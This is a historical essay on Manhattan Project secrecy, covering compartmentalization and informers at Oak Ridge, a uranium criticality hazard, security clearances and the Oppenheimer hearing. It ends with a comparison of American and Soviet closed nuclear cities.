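Oppenheimer let people at Los Alamos know more partly so they could tell which facts to keep secret. At Oak Ridge, the Army told workers to say nothing about their work, however trivial it seemed.

Every worker, from scientists to construction crews, signed a pledge of silence. Badges showed a photograph, job title and clearance level, and military police at checkpoints kept people out of buildings that their clearance did not cover. Billboards told workers that whatever they saw, did or heard on the site, they should "let it stay here". Security staff also used training films, slips in pay packets, stickers on telephones and editorials in the project's own newspapers. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History traces the campaign against "loose talk" to Groves's fear that an enemy could piece together the whole project from stray phrases and place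 names. Written rules required managers to organise employees into small teams, and forbade each team to inspect or discuss the work of the others.

When suspected espionage increased in 1943, Groves picked counterintelligence men to work undercover in ordinary-looking jobs in offices, laboratories and plants, where they set up listening posts and went through personnel records. The official history, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, also describes agents outside the fences, including one who worked as a hotel clerk for more than two years and another who started as a bellhop and was promoted to bell captain within months. Agents also posed as exterminators and gamblers.

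The Army also asked ordinary workers to inform on each other. Smith tells a story from the 43 Club, a post-war society for people who had been at Oak Ridge in 1943. At the end of its second meeting, a man said that during the war he had to keep a stack of blank cards. If he heard anyone talking about the project, he wrote down who they were, what they said and where, and posted the card to the "ACME Finance Company". If he heard nothing all week, he had to post a blank one. He asked whether anyone else had done this, and about half the people in the room put up their hands.

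The blank card meant that an informer who had lost interest would soon stand out, and that nobody who handled the post could tell from an envelope that its sender had reported someone. The informers evidently did not know about each other. One show of hands at a club is too little evidence to estimate how many there were, let alone to conclude that half of all residents were informers. But anyone who suspected that a neighbour might be reporting to the Army had a reason to keep quiet, however many informers there were.

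### What the security officers counted

The Manhattan District's official history, which Groves commissioned in late 1944, gives figures for the whole project and not for Oak Ridge alone. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it records:

| Type of case | Number |
|---|---|
| Loose talk or leaked information, since September 1943 | more than 1,500 |
| Violations of the rules for handling classified material, corrected | more than 1,200 |
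| Suspected espionage | about 100 |
| Suspected sabotage | about 200 |

If the count of leaks runs to the end of 1945, officers were opening about 55 cases a month. These figures partly depend on how hard the officers looked. A worker who told his wife something at home would not have been counted unless he or she repeated it.

Despite the sabotage figure, investigators never established a single case of sabotage by enemy agents. They looked into every fire, breakdown and accident without an obvious cause. When the first large magnets at Y-12 failed, the cause was rust and dirt in the cooling oil, which engineers blamed on the manufacturer. At the gaseous diffusion plant, somebody drove nails through the covering of vital electric cables. Officers never found the culprit, but thought disgruntled employees were responsible.

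The history was badly wrong about espionage. It concluded that prompt action had stopped any substantial amount of information from getting out. The Federation of American Scientists excuses this because officials were writing in 1944. But *Espionage Threatened the Manhattan Project, Declassified Report Says* (Batvinis, 2014), which reproduces a *New York Times* report, dates the security volume to December 1945. That date is more plausible given when Groves ordered the history. By then, counterintelligence agents had learned of Soviet spying at Los Alamos. Either the passage was written earlier, or its writers had not been told about the spying.

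A project employee caught talking was usually reprimanded, told how the Espionage Act might apply to him, and warned not to do it again. According to the history, punishment mattered less in keeping workers quiet than patriotism, loyalty, and their acceptance that publicity would help the enemy and spoil the surprise.

Much of this is probably true, but the officers were assessing their own work, and they had little choice of method. As the National Counterintelligence Center points out, they could not explain to workers why the secret mattered without revealing it, so they had to ask for silence on faith. The results also don't clearly separate loyalty from ignorance, because a disloyal calutron operator could have told a foreign agent about little more than a needle and some hairpins. The harder test of loyalty was among people who knew what they were making, and at least four of them at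 Los Alamos spied for the Soviet Union.

### Smokeless chimneys

Not telling workers what they were making made them harder to retain. Alex Wellerstein's blog Nuclear Secrecy quotes a 1947 radio programme in which George Turner, who seems to have managed workers at Oak Ridge, described trying to reassure men who thought they were wasting their time. One had watched two smokestacks for two months without seeing any smoke, decided that something funny was going on, and said he was leaving. The stacks were drawing fresh air into the plant. Workers also noticed that railway wagons arrived full and always left empty.

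Because nobody explained the work to them, people made up their own explanations. Security officers kept a catalogue of the rumours, including one that Eleanor Roosevelt was building a model socialist community there. The town's recreation association reported that workers never saw the results of their labour and so had nothing to take pride in. It organised sports in response, including 26 touch football teams and ten softball leagues with a total of 81 teams. Thousands of people were leaving Oak Ridge for many other reasons, so it is hard to say how many left because of the secrecy, but managers who could not tell workers what they were making had little to say to persuade them to stay.

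### The uranium in the next room

The most dangerous result of the policy was discovered by accident. In *Los Alamos From Below*, Feynman recalls that the staff at Oak Ridge could not correctly measure the uranium-235 in their samples, even though Los Alamos kept sending instructions. The physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on visiting. The Army objected that its policy was to keep Los Alamos's information in one place, but eventually let him go. At the plant, Segrè saw workers wheeling a large container of green uranium nitrate dissolved in water. He asked whether they planned to handle it the same way once it was purified, and when they said yes, he asked whether it would explode.

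A small lump of enriched uranium cannot sustain a chain reaction, because too many neutrons escape through the surface. When there is more uranium, or when separate containers of it stand closer together, more of the neutrons hit another uranium-235 nucleus before they escape. Water makes the danger of a chain reaction much greater because it slows the neutrons, and slow neutrons are far better at splitting uranium-235.

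Army officers knew roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb needed, which Feynman remembered as about 20 kilograms, and reasoned that the plant would never hold that much in one place. They did not know that uranium in a water solution can sustain a chain reaction with far less material. Feynman first says less than a tenth as much, then corrects this to a hundredth. An accident could have killed people nearby with radiation, though it would not have destroyed the town as a bomb would.

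The workers' ignorance was only part of the problem. The officers who made the safety judgement lacked some physics that was elementary at Los Alamos, and the physicists who knew it did not know how Oak Ridge stored its uranium. Szilard complained about this fault in compartmentalization.

Oppenheimer telegraphed Segrè to go through the whole plant and note where the enriched material would collect. At Los Alamos, one group calculated the safe limits for solutions in water, and Feynman's group did the same for dry powder in boxes. Feynman went to Oak Ridge to deliver the results. He found the situation worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed boxes piled up in one room, but not the boxes on the other side of the wall.

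A lieutenant then told Feynman that the colonel in charge wanted him to give the staff safety rules without explaining how neutrons worked. Feynman replied that people could not obey the rules unless they understood them. He added that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were fully informed, a line Oppenheimer had given him for emergencies. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed.

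The remedies were simple. Staff had to add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and keep the boxes further apart. The colonel's rules might have been enough for the uranium already in the storerooms, but no list drawn up in advance could cover every tank and pipe in the new plant that engineers were designing to handle the enriched material. After Feynman's lecture, they set up groups to do their own calculations.

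When Feynman came back a few months later to check the design, the engineers told him that no single stuck valve could cause a dangerous build-up of uranium. He could not read the blueprints, so he pointed at a symbol he did not recognise and asked what would happen if that valve stuck. The engineers traced the pipes on the drawings and saw that the design did have a fault there. Feynman got the credit, but it was the engineers who found the fault, and by then they knew what a build-up of uranium could do.

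Feynman told this decades later as a funny story in which he was the hero, and it is only his opinion that the plant would otherwise have blown up. The National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Scientists Richard P Feynman* confirms that he went to Oak Ridge to help with safety. By late 1945, the site had its own research group under Dixon Callihan, which was working out the safe masses and volumes for the gaseous diffusion plant (Y-12's *Oak Ridge Critical Experiment Facility (Building 9213)*). Understanding the danger did not guarantee safety, however. Louis Slotin of Los Alamos taught Callihan to do such experiments by stacking material by hand, and within weeks had a fatal accident in an experiment of his own. Callihan designed his next facility with remote controls.

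### When a rule can replace understanding

Some safety jobs could be done without an explanation. Mary Anne Bufard, who worked in a laundry at Oak Ridge, held each clean uniform up to an instrument and sent it back for another wash if she heard clicking. According to Nuclear Secrecy, she learned only after the Army had used the bomb that she was checking for radioactive contamination. Her ignorance was harmless because someone who understood radiation had chosen the instrument and the rule. Calutron operators had a needle to watch because someone who understood their work had likewise chosen it for them. The storerooms had no such instrument or rule because nobody who knew about slow neutrons had looked at how the containers were arranged.

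Even repetitive work can suffer when workers don't know its purpose, as a group at Los Alamos found. The Army had sent technically gifted young soldiers there to run punched-card machines for the bomb calculations, without telling them what the numbers meant. They finished three problems in nine months. Feynman then took over the group, and Oppenheimer got special permission for him to explain the work. The group finished nine problems in the next three months, nine times the earlier rate. The soldiers worked through the night without supervision and invented new programs. They also learned to correct an error by rerunning only the cards near it while the main calculation continued.

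The explanation was not the only reason the card operators improved, although Feynman gives it all the credit. A change of manager would surely have helped too, because the previous head of the group had become so absorbed in playing with the machines that he stopped supervising it. Some of the tricks also depended more on understanding the arithmetic than the bomb. Even so, it is hard to imagine people working that hard to improve a procedure without knowing its purpose. The card operators were most useful when they changed their procedure, whereas the Y-12 operators were good at following theirs unchanged, as the company wanted.

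Explaining the work to more people also increased the number who could betray it. Bill Ragan spent three years in what was probably the gaseous diffusion plant, watching a dial go from zero to 100 and turning a valve, and he could have told a Soviet agent little more than that. Fuchs, who understood the theory of gaseous diffusion, could give the Soviet Union figures for it.

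## Security clearances and the Oppenheimer hearing

The Army could keep a machine operator ignorant of what her plant made, but physicists had to understand the bomb to design it. The government used security clearances to decide which of them could know. During the war, officers often cleared people they did not fully trust, because the project needed them or because they already knew too much to exclude.

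### Safer inside than out

Vannevar Bush's letter of February 1942, which overruled the Navy's refusal to clear Arthur Compton, argued that a physicist whose trustworthiness was in doubt was safer inside the project than outside it. According to *Documents from Restricted Data*, newspapers and scientific journals had already speculated about fission, so Bush did not think anyone could keep the subject as secret as he would have liked. An oath and observation would at least limit what such a physicist could add to the speculation. But Bush did not yet favor taking in nearly every physicist who knew the subject, writing that "the time for this has certainly not arrived".

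This made clearance a form of control as well as a test of trust, because a cleared man was bound by an oath and could also lose his job. His argument is sound for what a physicist already knows, but weaker for what he would learn on the project. Klaus Fuchs, for example, had no atomic secrets to give the Soviet Union until Britain hired him.

The Army went further with people it suspected. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, agents identified the employees of the Berkeley Radiation Laboratory who were passing on information in 1943, and the laboratory dismissed them. The Army then drafted those it could and gave them harmless postings where it could observe them. The Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago later dismissed several suspects, among them a reserve officer whom the Army had called up and posted to northern Canada. Security officers found highly classified papers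 in his baggage and had him moved to the Pacific, where he could not pass on what he knew. Dismissal alone would have left these men free to talk to anyone, but because the country was at war, the Army could also conscript them.

Oppenheimer was the most important doubtful case. He held only an interim clearance when Groves chose him to direct Los Alamos in February 1943. He had supported several Communist-front organisations in the 1930s, and until the spring of 1942 he had given money for Spanish war relief through the Communist Party. His wife, brother and sister-in-law were former Communists. In June 1943 Lieutenant Colonel Boris Pash, who was investigating espionage at Berkeley, reported that Oppenheimer "may still be connected with the Communist Party".

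Pash suggested replacing Oppenheimer or training a deputy who could take over. But he recommended keeping Oppenheimer and telling him that the government knew about his affiliations and would tolerate no leaks. Pash expected him to cooperate to protect his reputation and the honour he would win if the bomb worked. He also proposed assigning Oppenheimer two bodyguards, who would tell him they were there to protect him from Axis agents but would also monitor him.

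In July Groves called Oppenheimer absolutely essential and ordered the clearance "irrespective of the information which you have concerning Mr. Oppenheimer". He later admitted that no agency responsible only for military security would have cleared Oppenheimer.

### How a clearance works

In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency, took over the nuclear weapons program from the Army. The Atomic Energy Act required the FBI to investigate everyone who held a wartime clearance, and the AEC to certify them again. Congress added this rule after Canada announced the arrest of 22 people exposed by Igor Gouzenko, a Soviet cipher clerk who had defected. For Oppenheimer's review, the FBI interviewed two dozen of his associates. In August 1947 the commissioners voted unanimously to give him a Q clearance, which the AEC required for the most sensitive nuclear information. By then he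 had chaired the AEC's main scientific advisory committee for seven months.

*Physical Lab Security* (Piccolo, 2021) quotes the Los Alamos historian Ellen McGehee, who sees no dramatic change in clearance policy after the war. The basic procedure has lasted, and the Department of Energy's *Personnel Security* (2022) contains the current rules for the weapons laboratories and plants.

An employer first has to show that a particular job requires access to classified information. Managers may not request clearances for unspecified future work or to build a pool of cleared staff. A Q clearance gives access to all levels of Restricted Data, the legal category that covers nuclear weapons information, and to the most sensitive nuclear material. An L clearance covers only the lowest level of Restricted Data and less sensitive nuclear material. The two are roughly equivalent to Top Secret and Secret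 clearances elsewhere in government, but someone with an ordinary Top Secret clearance still needs separate approval to see Restricted Data.

An applicant for a clearance fills in a questionnaire about their life and contacts, and a federal employee sends it to the investigators. According to the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Security*, the investigators may check fingerprints, credit and other records, and interview people to verify the applicant's character, loyalty, homes, jobs and education.

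Trained federal employees then judge the results against government-wide guidelines. Contractors may help but may not make the final decision to grant a clearance. If the officials find nothing of concern, they must grant it. Otherwise, they can send the applicant written questions, hold an interview, ask for a financial statement, order a psychiatric evaluation or consult counterintelligence officers. A successful applicant signs a nondisclosure agreement and remains subject to need-to-know.

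Clearance holders must complete a new questionnaire every five years until the Department finishes moving to continuous vetting, in which computers regularly check government and commercial databases for signs of trouble. When a holder leaves or changes jobs and no longer needs classified information, the employer has three working days to tell the security office, which then has three more to withdraw the clearance. Departing employees sign a statement acknowledging that they must still keep the secrets.

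Officials often miss these deadlines. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Personnel Security Clearances and Badge Access Controls for Separated Employees* (2021) examined 235 clearances held by people who had left their jobs and found that officials had not ended 70 of them within the four working days then allowed. One person who left in November 2016 was still active in the badge system in July 2018.

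Deciding whom to reject is the harder problem. In 1950 Congress considered requiring scientists to pass an FBI loyalty investigation before they could receive government contracts. World History Commons' *Harvard Physics Department asserts that investigations threaten national security, 1950* describes the physicists' objection that disloyal applicants were very rare and that heavy-handed attempts to find them would damage everyone else's morale.

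A simple calculation supports them. Los Alamos had 2,500 staff and at least four spies. If investigators could spot 90% of spies and wrongly suspected only 5% of loyal people, they would reject three or four spies and about 125 loyal staff, so about 97% of those rejected would be loyal. These error rates are invented, and real investigators would probably do worse. For a laboratory short of physicists, losing 125 loyal people might well be worse than the spying. Groves could weigh the two harms because he was responsible for both building the bomb and protecting it.

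### The hearing of 1954

By 1953 Oppenheimer had powerful enemies. In 1949 his advisory committee had unanimously opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, which President Truman then approved. Also in 1949, Oppenheimer had humiliated Lewis Strauss, then a commissioner of the AEC and by 1953 its chairman, at a congressional hearing on exports of radioactive isotopes.

In November 1953 William Borden, a former executive director of the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, wrote to the director of the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. The letter contained little new evidence. The government had already watched Oppenheimer for eleven years, and its agents had bugged his home and office, tapped his telephone and opened his mail. But President Eisenhower worried that the charge might be true and about how he would look if he ignored it. He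 ordered a "blank wall" between Oppenheimer and atomic secrets.

On 21 December Strauss told Oppenheimer that his clearance was suspended and gave him a day to decide whether to resign as an AEC consultant. Oppenheimer asked for a hearing instead. Kenneth Nichols, the AEC's general manager and Groves's wartime subordinate, brought the formal charges. Of his 24 allegations, 23 concerned Oppenheimer's left-wing associations between 1938 and 1946 and his dealings with security officers. The last was that Oppenheimer had opposed the hydrogen bomb. Nichols wrote that he was unhappy about including that charge and that he considered Oppenheimer loyal.

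The most damaging charge concerned Haakon Chevalier, a friend who taught French at Berkeley. Early in 1943 Chevalier told Oppenheimer that he knew of someone who could pass technical information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused, but did not report the conversation until August. He then told Pash, falsely, that three men had been approached, and would not name Chevalier until Groves ordered him to. Pash secretly recorded him, and in 1954 the AEC's lawyer, Roger Robb, produced the transcript and asked Oppenheimer why he had lied. He answered, "Because I was an idiot."

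The hearing ran from 12 April to 6 May before a board of a university president, an industrialist and a chemist. The board members had gone through Oppenheimer's FBI file with Robb beforehand, but refused to let Oppenheimer's lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, join them. Garrison did not have the emergency clearance that Robb had, and at least three times he and his colleagues had to go out of the room, leaving Oppenheimer without a lawyer. Robb questioned witnesses from secret documents that the defence could not read.

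Groves testified that he had been right to hire Oppenheimer, but that under the rules of 1954 he "would not clear Dr. Oppenheimer today". The standard for clearance had therefore become much stricter since the war, even if the procedure had changed little. Edward Teller, who had long wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, called Oppenheimer loyal but said he would prefer to see the country's vital interests in hands he understood better. Many other leading scientists, including Bethe and Fermi, spoke in Oppenheimer's defence, as did Bush.

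On 27 May the board voted two to one against restoring Oppenheimer's clearance, even though it had found him loyal and discreet with atomic secrets. The final decision belonged to the commissioners. The Atomic Energy Commission (1954) described the issue as whether national security warranted his "continued access to restricted data". On 29 June, the day before his contract was due to expire, the commission announced that Strauss and three others had voted to deny him access. Henry Smyth, who had written the official report of 1945, dissented.

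The government barred Oppenheimer from secrets after finding that he had kept them. It could do this because a clearance is a prediction about whether someone can be trusted, and the government does not have to prove a crime to deny one. The majority cited associations they considered imprudent and "fundamental defects" in Oppenheimer's character, especially his lies to security officers. Smyth thought Oppenheimer had made mistakes but was not a security risk, and he regarded the security system as a means to an end.

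On 16 December 2022 the Secretary of Energy, Jennifer Granholm, annulled the decision because the AEC had broken its own rules. Wellerstein (2022), in *Oppenheimer*, calls the case political character assassination, but thinks that a fair hearing would probably have ended the same way. Granholm's order did not imply that lying to security officers was acceptable, and Wellerstein doubts that any government could imply that it was. He may be right about how the 1954 board would have ruled. But the AEC had known most of the same facts in 1947, when it cleared Oppenheimer unanimously, and his political position had changed since then.

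People in Oppenheimer's position have somewhat better protection today. Under the Department of Energy's rules, employees whom officials propose to reject can have their cases reviewed under separate regulations, and officials may not act solely on unverified information from automated checks. A lawyer who needs specific classified documents to represent a client can apply for one-time access, which would have helped Oppenheimer's lawyer, Garrison. The Secretary can still end a clearance in the interest of national security, and employees have no right of review when a clearance ends simply because their job has ended. The AEC could have ended Oppenheimer's access without a hearing by letting his contract expire.

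### One customer

The decision could only keep new secrets from Oppenheimer, who still knew the old ones, and by Bush's reasoning of 1942 it was better to keep such a man under an employer's control. As a punishment, however, it was severe. A weapons scientist in 1954 could not take his skills to a competitor, as a chemist who lost a job at a paint company could, because the government owned the weapons laboratories and the bombs they designed, and controlled access to the information. Without a clearance, he could not lawfully read new research in his own speciality.

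Oppenheimer kept his job as director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, a private research institute where he did not need to read secret papers. But his career advising the government on nuclear weapons, which had given him his influence, was over. A younger scientist who had spent ten years designing weapons might have had to start again in another field.

Some people close to Oppenheimer suffered more than he did, and not only because of clearances. His brother Frank lost his university post after the war, could not find work in physics for a decade, and became a cattle rancher. Two of Oppenheimer's former students, David Bohm and Bernard Peters, left the country, and a third, Ross Lomanitz, worked as a labourer. Their troubles mostly followed congressional investigations of Communists. The government could bar people from weapons work by itself, but it could keep them out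 of physics altogether only if universities and private employers cooperated.

The case also frightened scientists who still had clearances. The Federation of American Scientists reported in June 1954 that its University of Illinois chapter expected physicists willing to work for the government to be charged soon with having associated with Oppenheimer. By including his advice on the hydrogen bomb among the charges, the AEC had given its other advisers a reason to keep unpopular opinions to themselves. The AEC had promised that the hearing would stay confidential, but in June it published the 992-page transcript, and many of Teller's colleagues shunned him for his testimony.

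### How many people the government can clear

The Department of Energy has over 13,000 federal employees and 120,000 contractor staff, according to *Nuclear Security* (2023), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. Officials told the auditors that "a significant percentage" had clearances for sensitive nuclear information. Some people who handle nuclear explosives or certain materials also go through a separate programme that checks their mental and physical reliability.

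According to the Inspector General, 2,241 of the 10,129 people who left between October 2015 and May 2018 held a clearance, or about 22%. If the same share of today's workforce is cleared, roughly 29,000 people hold clearances, counting all levels. The real number is probably higher, since the Department of Energy reports that its weapons laboratories, plants and sites alone employ about 60,000 people, and many of their jobs must involve classified work.

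Waiting times vary widely from year to year. ClearanceJobs (2018), a recruitment site for cleared workers, reported an average of 385 days for a top-secret-level case early that year, including 344 for the investigation. It later published much shorter times for fiscal 2024, though these exclude the slowest tenth of cases. ClearanceJobs' *Department of Energy Shares FY25 Q2 Security Clearance Processing Metrics* (2025) adds figures for early 2025.

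| Type of case | Early 2018 | Fiscal 2024, fastest 90% | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, top-secret level (Q) | 385 days | 144–174 days | |
| New, secret level (L) | 177 days | 82–98 days | 96 days |
| Renewal, top-secret level (Q) | 551 days | | 239 days |

Even a five-month wait for a clearance is a long time to pay a specialist who cannot yet do the job. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (1987) found that slow clearances lowered productivity, raised costs and created security concerns. Officials can grant temporary access in urgent cases or accept another agency's recent investigation, but neither option removes the need for an investigation.

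Renewals strain the clearance system as much as new applications do. In the mid-1980s the Department of Energy decided to reinvestigate every clearance holder every five years. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (1987) found that the Department could not keep up and might have cleared people with serious drug or alcohol problems. By 1988 the backlog had reached about 135,000 cases. GAO's follow-up audit, *Nuclear Security* (1993), reported that the Department then completed about 27,000 reinvestigations and 21,000 new cases a year, and cut the backlog to 1,033 by June 1993.

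Those figures give a sense of how large a cleared workforce can be. If an agency reinvestigates its *N* clearance holders every *T* years, and replaces a fraction *q* of them each year, it has to handle about

*N*(1/*T* + *q*)

cases a year. With renewals every five years and 10% of the staff leaving annually, 48,000 cases a year would support about 160,000 clearance holders. Turnover changes the answer a great deal. At the Oak Ridge plants' wartime rate of 6.6% a month, or nearly 80% a year, few people would have stayed long enough to need a renewal, but the same 48,000 cases would have supported only about 60,000 of them. At the rate at which construction workers left Hanford, the number falls to 20,000. The Manhattan Project could not have investigated its whole workforce thoroughly, and it avoided having to by telling most of them very little.

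More money could pay for more investigators and train more officials to judge their findings, but it would not change who is eligible. Only American citizens can hold a Department of Energy clearance. In rare cases the Department gives a foreigner limited access, if a project urgently needs their unusual skills and no qualified citizen is available. The foreigner may then see only what the government is willing to release to their country. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when his team started the first nuclear reactor in December 1942. Italy was at war with the United States, so under today's rules he could have learned almost nothing about the project.

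## Closed cities in the United States and the Soviet Union

At Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, the US government used security clearances to control what workers could learn on the job. It also owned their houses, and for years outsiders needed a pass to enter either town. The Soviet Union also built closed nuclear towns, left them off maps, and gave their residents a better life than most Soviet citizens had. Oak Ridge opened to the public in 1949 and Los Alamos in 1957, but the two main Soviet towns stayed closed even after the Soviet Union collapsed.

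### The government as landlord

The Army took 59,000 acres in Tennessee for Oak Ridge and removed the families who farmed there. It first planned housing for about 13,000 people, but by 1945 the town had 75,000, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Oak Ridge, TN*. Groves decided that running a town would take up too much of Nichols's time, according to Y-12 National Security Complex's *A brief overview of some historical details of the city* (2013). He gave the job to a contractor, the Roane-Anderson Company, which managed all the housing. In July 1945, about half the residents had houses or apartments and the rest lived in dormitories, trailers and huts, according to an account from that month reproduced in the National Park Service's *(H)our History Lesson*. A family house cost $22 to $75 a month.

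When the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over Los Alamos in 1947, it owned every house, sidewalk and sewer pipe in town, according to the Los Alamos Historical Society's *Housing Shortage an Issue in 1960s, As Well*. *Notes on Los Alamos* (Meade, 2017) reproduces an anonymous report describing the town in late 1953, when it had 3,411 dwellings. The laboratory had the use of 1,985, and the Zia Company, which maintained the town, had 536. The other 890 went to the AEC's own staff and to everyone else, including teachers, hospital workers and shopkeepers. The AEC had arranged for each group of employers to assign its own share.

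At Los Alamos, a childless couple normally got one bedroom and a couple with one child got two. Pay and length of employment also affected which homes people could have. The laboratory's director, Norris Bradbury, complained about these rules to a congressional hearing in 1962, asking where else an employer's rules decided a person's choice of home. The Atomic Energy Commission also chose which shops could open. Central New Mexico Community College's *The History of New Mexico* describes a merchant whose family could not have one of the newer houses that scientists lived in, however much he could pay.

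Residents held their houses under a lease or licence from the AEC or its property contractor, according to the U.S. Code (1994), so a family that moved away had no house to sell. These rules imply that a worker who quit or lost his job would also lose his home, unless another employer in town hired him and had a house free. How strictly managers applied this is less clear, but a Los Alamos scientist who lost his clearance in the 1950s could expect to lose his job, and probably his house and his children's places at school.

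Entering the town was much easier than entering the laboratory. Everyone over 13 needed a pass, but residents could get one for a guest if they took responsibility for the guest's conduct. According to McClenahan's *Los Alamos Notes Little Effect From Opening Its Gates*, visitors had to apply a day ahead and name the person they were visiting. Visiting school sports teams needed a pass for everyone on the bus. The technical areas required a Q clearance.

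### Opening the gates

In June 1948 John Franklin, the AEC's manager at Oak Ridge, announced that he wanted to open the town. He thought that new fences around the plants, and guardhouses on the roads to them, would protect the secrets just as well. He had also concluded that the government could not keep paying for wartime levels of service. Four days later, about 200 residents at a council meeting voted ten to one against the plan, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex. The AEC opened the town anyway on 19 March 1949, at a ceremony attended by the Vice-President.

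Sources disagree about when Hanford became more open. Piccolo writes that Hanford and Oak Ridge became more open in 1953, but also dates the removal of Oak Ridge's fence to 1949. Central New Mexico Community College states that the fences at both places came down within four years of the war.

Los Alamos stayed closed for another eight years. According to Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) records, a local committee appointed in June 1953 found that the security reason for closing the town "has changed radically and is disappearing". The AEC was already protecting the laboratory even though 13,000 people lived next to it and people made about 100,000 business and social visits a year. The committee also called the controls expensive and a nuisance. The records show that in December the AEC's regional office recommended removing the controls by June 1955 without changing how the laboratory was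 guarded. According to Piccolo, the AEC had hesitated to open the town in the early 1950s because of the hydrogen bomb and Cold War tension, but eventually decided that the gates cost too much.

Los Alamos opened to the public on 18 February 1957, four days after the announcement. In a poll of every tenth resident, more people had favored keeping the town closed than opening it. They worried about burglars, salesmen and, according to *Newsweek*, unexpected visits from in-laws. By May a local newspaper reported that no crime wave had followed. The lack of a crime wave is not evidence about espionage, but the AEC had evidently decided that it could protect the secrets by guarding the buildings that held them.

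The government remained the landlord for some time after it opened the gates. The Library of Congress' *The Atomic Energy Commission Sells Houses* (2013) traces the sale of homes to a 1955 law covering Oak Ridge and Richland, the town that served Hanford. Congress added Los Alamos in 1962, and sales there began in 1965 or 1966. Many residents were in no hurry for self-government. In March 1953 Oak Ridge voted four to one against becoming an ordinary self-governing city, a step it took only around 1960. Christopher Holloway's *Oak Ridge* (2024) quotes residents who worried about paying taxes and remembered never locking their doors. At Los Alamos, a panel appointed by the Atomic Energy Commission found that few people wanted more self-government if they had to pay for it.

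### Arzamas-16 and Ozersk

The Soviet Union founded its counterpart to Los Alamos in April 1946, at a former monastery about 250 miles from Moscow. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Closed Cities* (2017), officials first called it Arzamas-60 because it was 60 kilometres from the city of Arzamas, then changed the name to Arzamas-16 when they realised the number might give away the location. Residents called it "Los Arzamas". The town is now called Sarov.

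By 1948 the Soviet authorities had completely cut off Arzamas-16, a closed city where scientists designed nuclear weapons. They left its residents out of the census. They did not trust typists, so scientists had to write their reports by hand, using code words such as "zero points" for neutrons. The leading scientists had bodyguards day and night, and there were informers everywhere. When the physicist Andrei Sakharov visited in 1949, Yakov Zeldovich advised him that "the less you know that doesn't concern you, the better off you'll be". Zeldovich added that the chief designer, Yulii Khariton, had taken on the burden of knowing everything.

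In return, the scientists lived well. Lev Altshuler, a physicist there, recalled that very large salaries, along with food and goods, removed "all material questions". Residents were also exempt from military service.

The plutonium city, now called Ozersk, was in the southern Urals and served the Mayak plant, the Soviet equivalent of Hanford. It had at least two code names, Chelyabinsk-40 and Chelyabinsk-65. Secret police commanders chose a site where two footpaths crossed in the woods and brought in prisoners from the Gulag, the Soviet system of forced-labour camps. The prisoners built first a construction camp, then a road, then housing. Officials required trustworthy prisoners and excluded Germans, Ukrainians, Balts, political prisoners and hardened criminals as untrustworthy, but managers did not follow the rule strictly. According to the Federation of American Scientists, 70,000 forced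 labourers built the first plutonium reactor, which opened in June 1948.

*Atomized urbanism* (Siddiqi, 2021) argues that the Soviet closed cities took their physical isolation and their evasive language from the Gulag. At Ozersk, barbed wire surrounded free workers as well as prisoners, and nobody could enter or leave without permission. Many people in the closed cities never left. *ZATO* (Novikov, 2016) reports that residents had to tell outsiders they came from the nearest big city. The Americans had concealed residents' location in a milder way during the war, when everyone at Los Alamos had the address "P.O. Box 1663, Santa Fe".

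Life in Ozersk was hard at first, with poor housing and heavy drinking. It improved after Stalin died in 1953. The government built new apartments, shops and cinemas, and introduced a five-day week and holiday resorts for nuclear workers. At one point, residents had two to twenty times as many cars and appliances as the average Soviet citizen. The city eventually grew to 100,000 people, about eight times the population of Los Alamos in 1953.

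### What kept people in, and what kept them quiet

A fence keeps strangers away from people who know secrets, and makes those who do get in easier to watch. Arzamas-16 used informers as well as a fence, and the town was left off maps, so anyone hoping to recruit a scientist first had to find it. The fence at Los Alamos gave much less protection after the war, when residents could travel freely and invite guests. It had holes even during the war. Feynman repeatedly walked out through the gate and came back in through a gap, until the sergeant on duty noticed that he kept leaving without coming in through the gate.

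Dependence on an employer affects people even when they can leave. The best evidence comes from Ozersk, where an underground tank of radioactive waste at the Mayak plant overheated and exploded on 29 September 1957. The historian Kate Brown reports in *The Kyshtym Explosion* that about 3,000 employees quit and left over the following months, so employees could leave by then. Some soon asked to come back because the shops outside were empty and services were miserable. Managers also helped stop the departures by spending 11 million roubles on reassuring residents and using the gates to turn away contaminated vehicles.

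The 3,000 who left had heard about the explosion or seen the fallout, and they now lived outside the fence. Yet by Brown's account, the first public mention of the city was in a book that the dissident biologist Zhores Medvedev published in the United States in 1979. The former employees had signed oaths of secrecy, but they may have kept quiet less out of loyalty than because they risked punishment and the state-controlled press would not have printed their stories. The American government did not control the newspapers, so it would have needed other ways to keep 3,000 former employees silent.

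The American towns also had weaker material incentives to keep people from leaving. A family that gave up a government house at Los Alamos could rent another in Albuquerque and shop in well-stocked stores, but a family that left Ozersk lost things that were hard to buy elsewhere in the Soviet Union. The Soviet privileges were powerful because the rest of the country was so poor, and even a generous employer in a rich country would struggle to offer as large an advantage.

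### Contented residents, contaminated neighbours

Many residents valued the arrangement. When officials polled Ozersk residents in 1989 and 1999 about opening the city, the residents chose to keep it closed, and half of the nuclear scientists said they would leave if it opened. The Wilson Center's summary of Brown's book *Plutopia* describes people who were happy to exchange rights for material security. Someone who grew up in Ozersk remembered being shocked at age six when he saw a beggar for the first time, in another city.

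The people of Oak Ridge also wanted to keep their gates, and they said so at a public meeting with no secret police to fear, which suggests that these views were not simply the product of fear or propaganda. Safe streets and subsidised services appealed to residents in both countries. The Soviet polls leave out people who had already left, people whom the authorities had refused to admit, and the prisoners who built the city.

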